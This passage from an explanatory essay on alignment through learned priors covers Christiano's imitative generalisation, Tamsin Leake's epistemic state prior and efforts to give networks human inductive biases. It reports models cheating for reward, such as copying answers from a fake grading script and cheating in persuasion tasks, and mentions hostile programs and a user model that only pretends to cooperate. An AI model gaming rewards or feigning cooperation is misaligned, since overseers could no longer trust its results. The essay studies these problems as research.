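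The limitations also matter for Christiano's proposal. In two of the three tasks, no set of instructions earned as much reward as adjusting the weights. If a model already cheated without being told to, the instructions didn't necessarily mention it, because a text records only what its reader needs to be told. The reader's existing prior can therefore stay hidden. Some harmless-looking phrases also caused cheating. For example, telling the model that it was designed to work with a grading script made it more likely to copy answers from a fake script. Nobody scored the instructions for plausibility during the search, so the experiment tested whether learned knowledge can be readable, but not whether a human prior would select the right knowledge.

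Written guidance alone may not have a lasting effect on a model. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes attempts to stop language models from cheating when they are rewarded for persuading others. The instructions defined acceptable and unacceptable strategies, and in some versions the models were first trained on examples of honest persuasion. The paper concludes that such knowledge isn't enough to prevent cheating durably while the reward stays the same. Imitative generalisation does include plausibility in the score, but the husky figures show that a fixed scoring advantage can also be overtaken.

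### A prior over what the user believes

Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, proposes learning about one person's beliefs instead of a general body of knowledge. In her scheme, an AI would let a user talk with a version of themselves that had reflected for a very long time. As in Christiano's earlier work on indirect normativity, the AI needs a prior to work out who the user is and what that person would say. Leake wants to avoid weighting programs by length, because hypotheses with hostile goals might dominate under that weighting.

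Her alternative, the epistemic state prior, is a distribution over the probabilities the user might give to statements. The user would mark some of their messages as claims, and the AI would infer their other beliefs from these. Suppose the user says that A is 90% likely and that "if A, then B" is 95% likely. A perfectly coherent person would have to give B a probability of at least 85%. Leake's prior would put most of its weight on values near or above that figure, but would leave some for the possibility that the user hadn't made the connection.

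Since full coherence would make the user certain of every mathematical truth, Leake requires coherence only for very simple steps, such as treating "A and B" as the same claim as "B and A". For longer chains of inference, the prior would pull the user's beliefs towards consistency without enforcing it. Mathematically equivalent statements can still get different probabilities, because the prior is about expressions as the user understands them.

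Leake would also set expectations for how much information the user's beliefs contain, and how much those beliefs change from one second to the next. A simplicity prior, by contrast, always favours the smallest amount. If the AI expected a person's beliefs to take about a billion bits to specify, it would not favour a hypothesis for needing only a thousand.

The proposal removes the assumption that a reasoner knows every logical fact, and it may reduce the advantage of short, hostile programs. The designer still has to choose the expected amount of information, which simple steps to permit and how strongly to push towards consistency. Leake only sketches the mathematics and isn't sure how to combine the constraints. She also worries that weighting systems of inference rules by their simplicity could bring back the program-length prior in another form, since a set of rules can function as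 a program.

A commenter asked what would happen if the user made a fundamental mistake that wasn't obvious, or made claims with little connection to the relevant facts. Leake's prior is meant to describe the user, so it would be correct to include the user's mistaken beliefs, but harmful if the AI then used those beliefs to predict the world. She notes that the prior doesn't have to contain an exact model of the user, as long as it contains one that would hand control back to the real person. But finding such a model and distinguishing it from one that only pretends to cooperate is much of the original problem.

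### Giving networks human inductive biases

A designer could also try to change a network's own prior. Researchers call this its inductive bias, the tendency to learn some rules over others that fit the same data. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that ordinary testing can't ensure safety, because two networks can do equally well in training but compute their answers in different ways and then behave differently outside it. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) calls a preference for simplicity a good prior on average, but notes that other researchers blame it for shortcuts like the one in the husky example.

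Networks don't have to keep the biases they start with. According to *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), networks trained from scratch often rely on shallow rules, but networks already trained on a large body of data can have entirely different biases. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) adds that the limits on what a large network can represent matter less than its preferences among the things it can represent. If so, the main fault in a network's prior is probably that it gives hypotheses the wrong weights, which data can correct, rather than that it leaves hypotheses out. The paper cites an experiment in which every "impossible" language variant tested was harder for networks to learn than English, but it doesn't claim that networks share every human bias.

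Some researchers train for human biases directly. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) describes adjusting a vision network with human gaze data and testing it for three known human tendencies, including a preference for looking at living things. It also reports that others have given networks an aversion to spiders. But human biases are only a rough guide to the genuine prior. A designer who is afraid of spiders may not want an AI to overestimate the danger they pose, and gaze data doesn't distinguish the biases people would endorse on reflection from those they would reject.

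It is also hard to check whether a network's biases match ours. *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning* (2026), a comparison of children and networks, notes as a flaw that much earlier work gave people and machines only loosely similar tasks. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) says that researchers can't yet compare the biases of network designs precisely except by testing them, and that they choose designs largely by trial and error. In the husky example, a few photos taken on grass would expose the white-pixel rule, but somebody would have to notice the snow first to know to try them.
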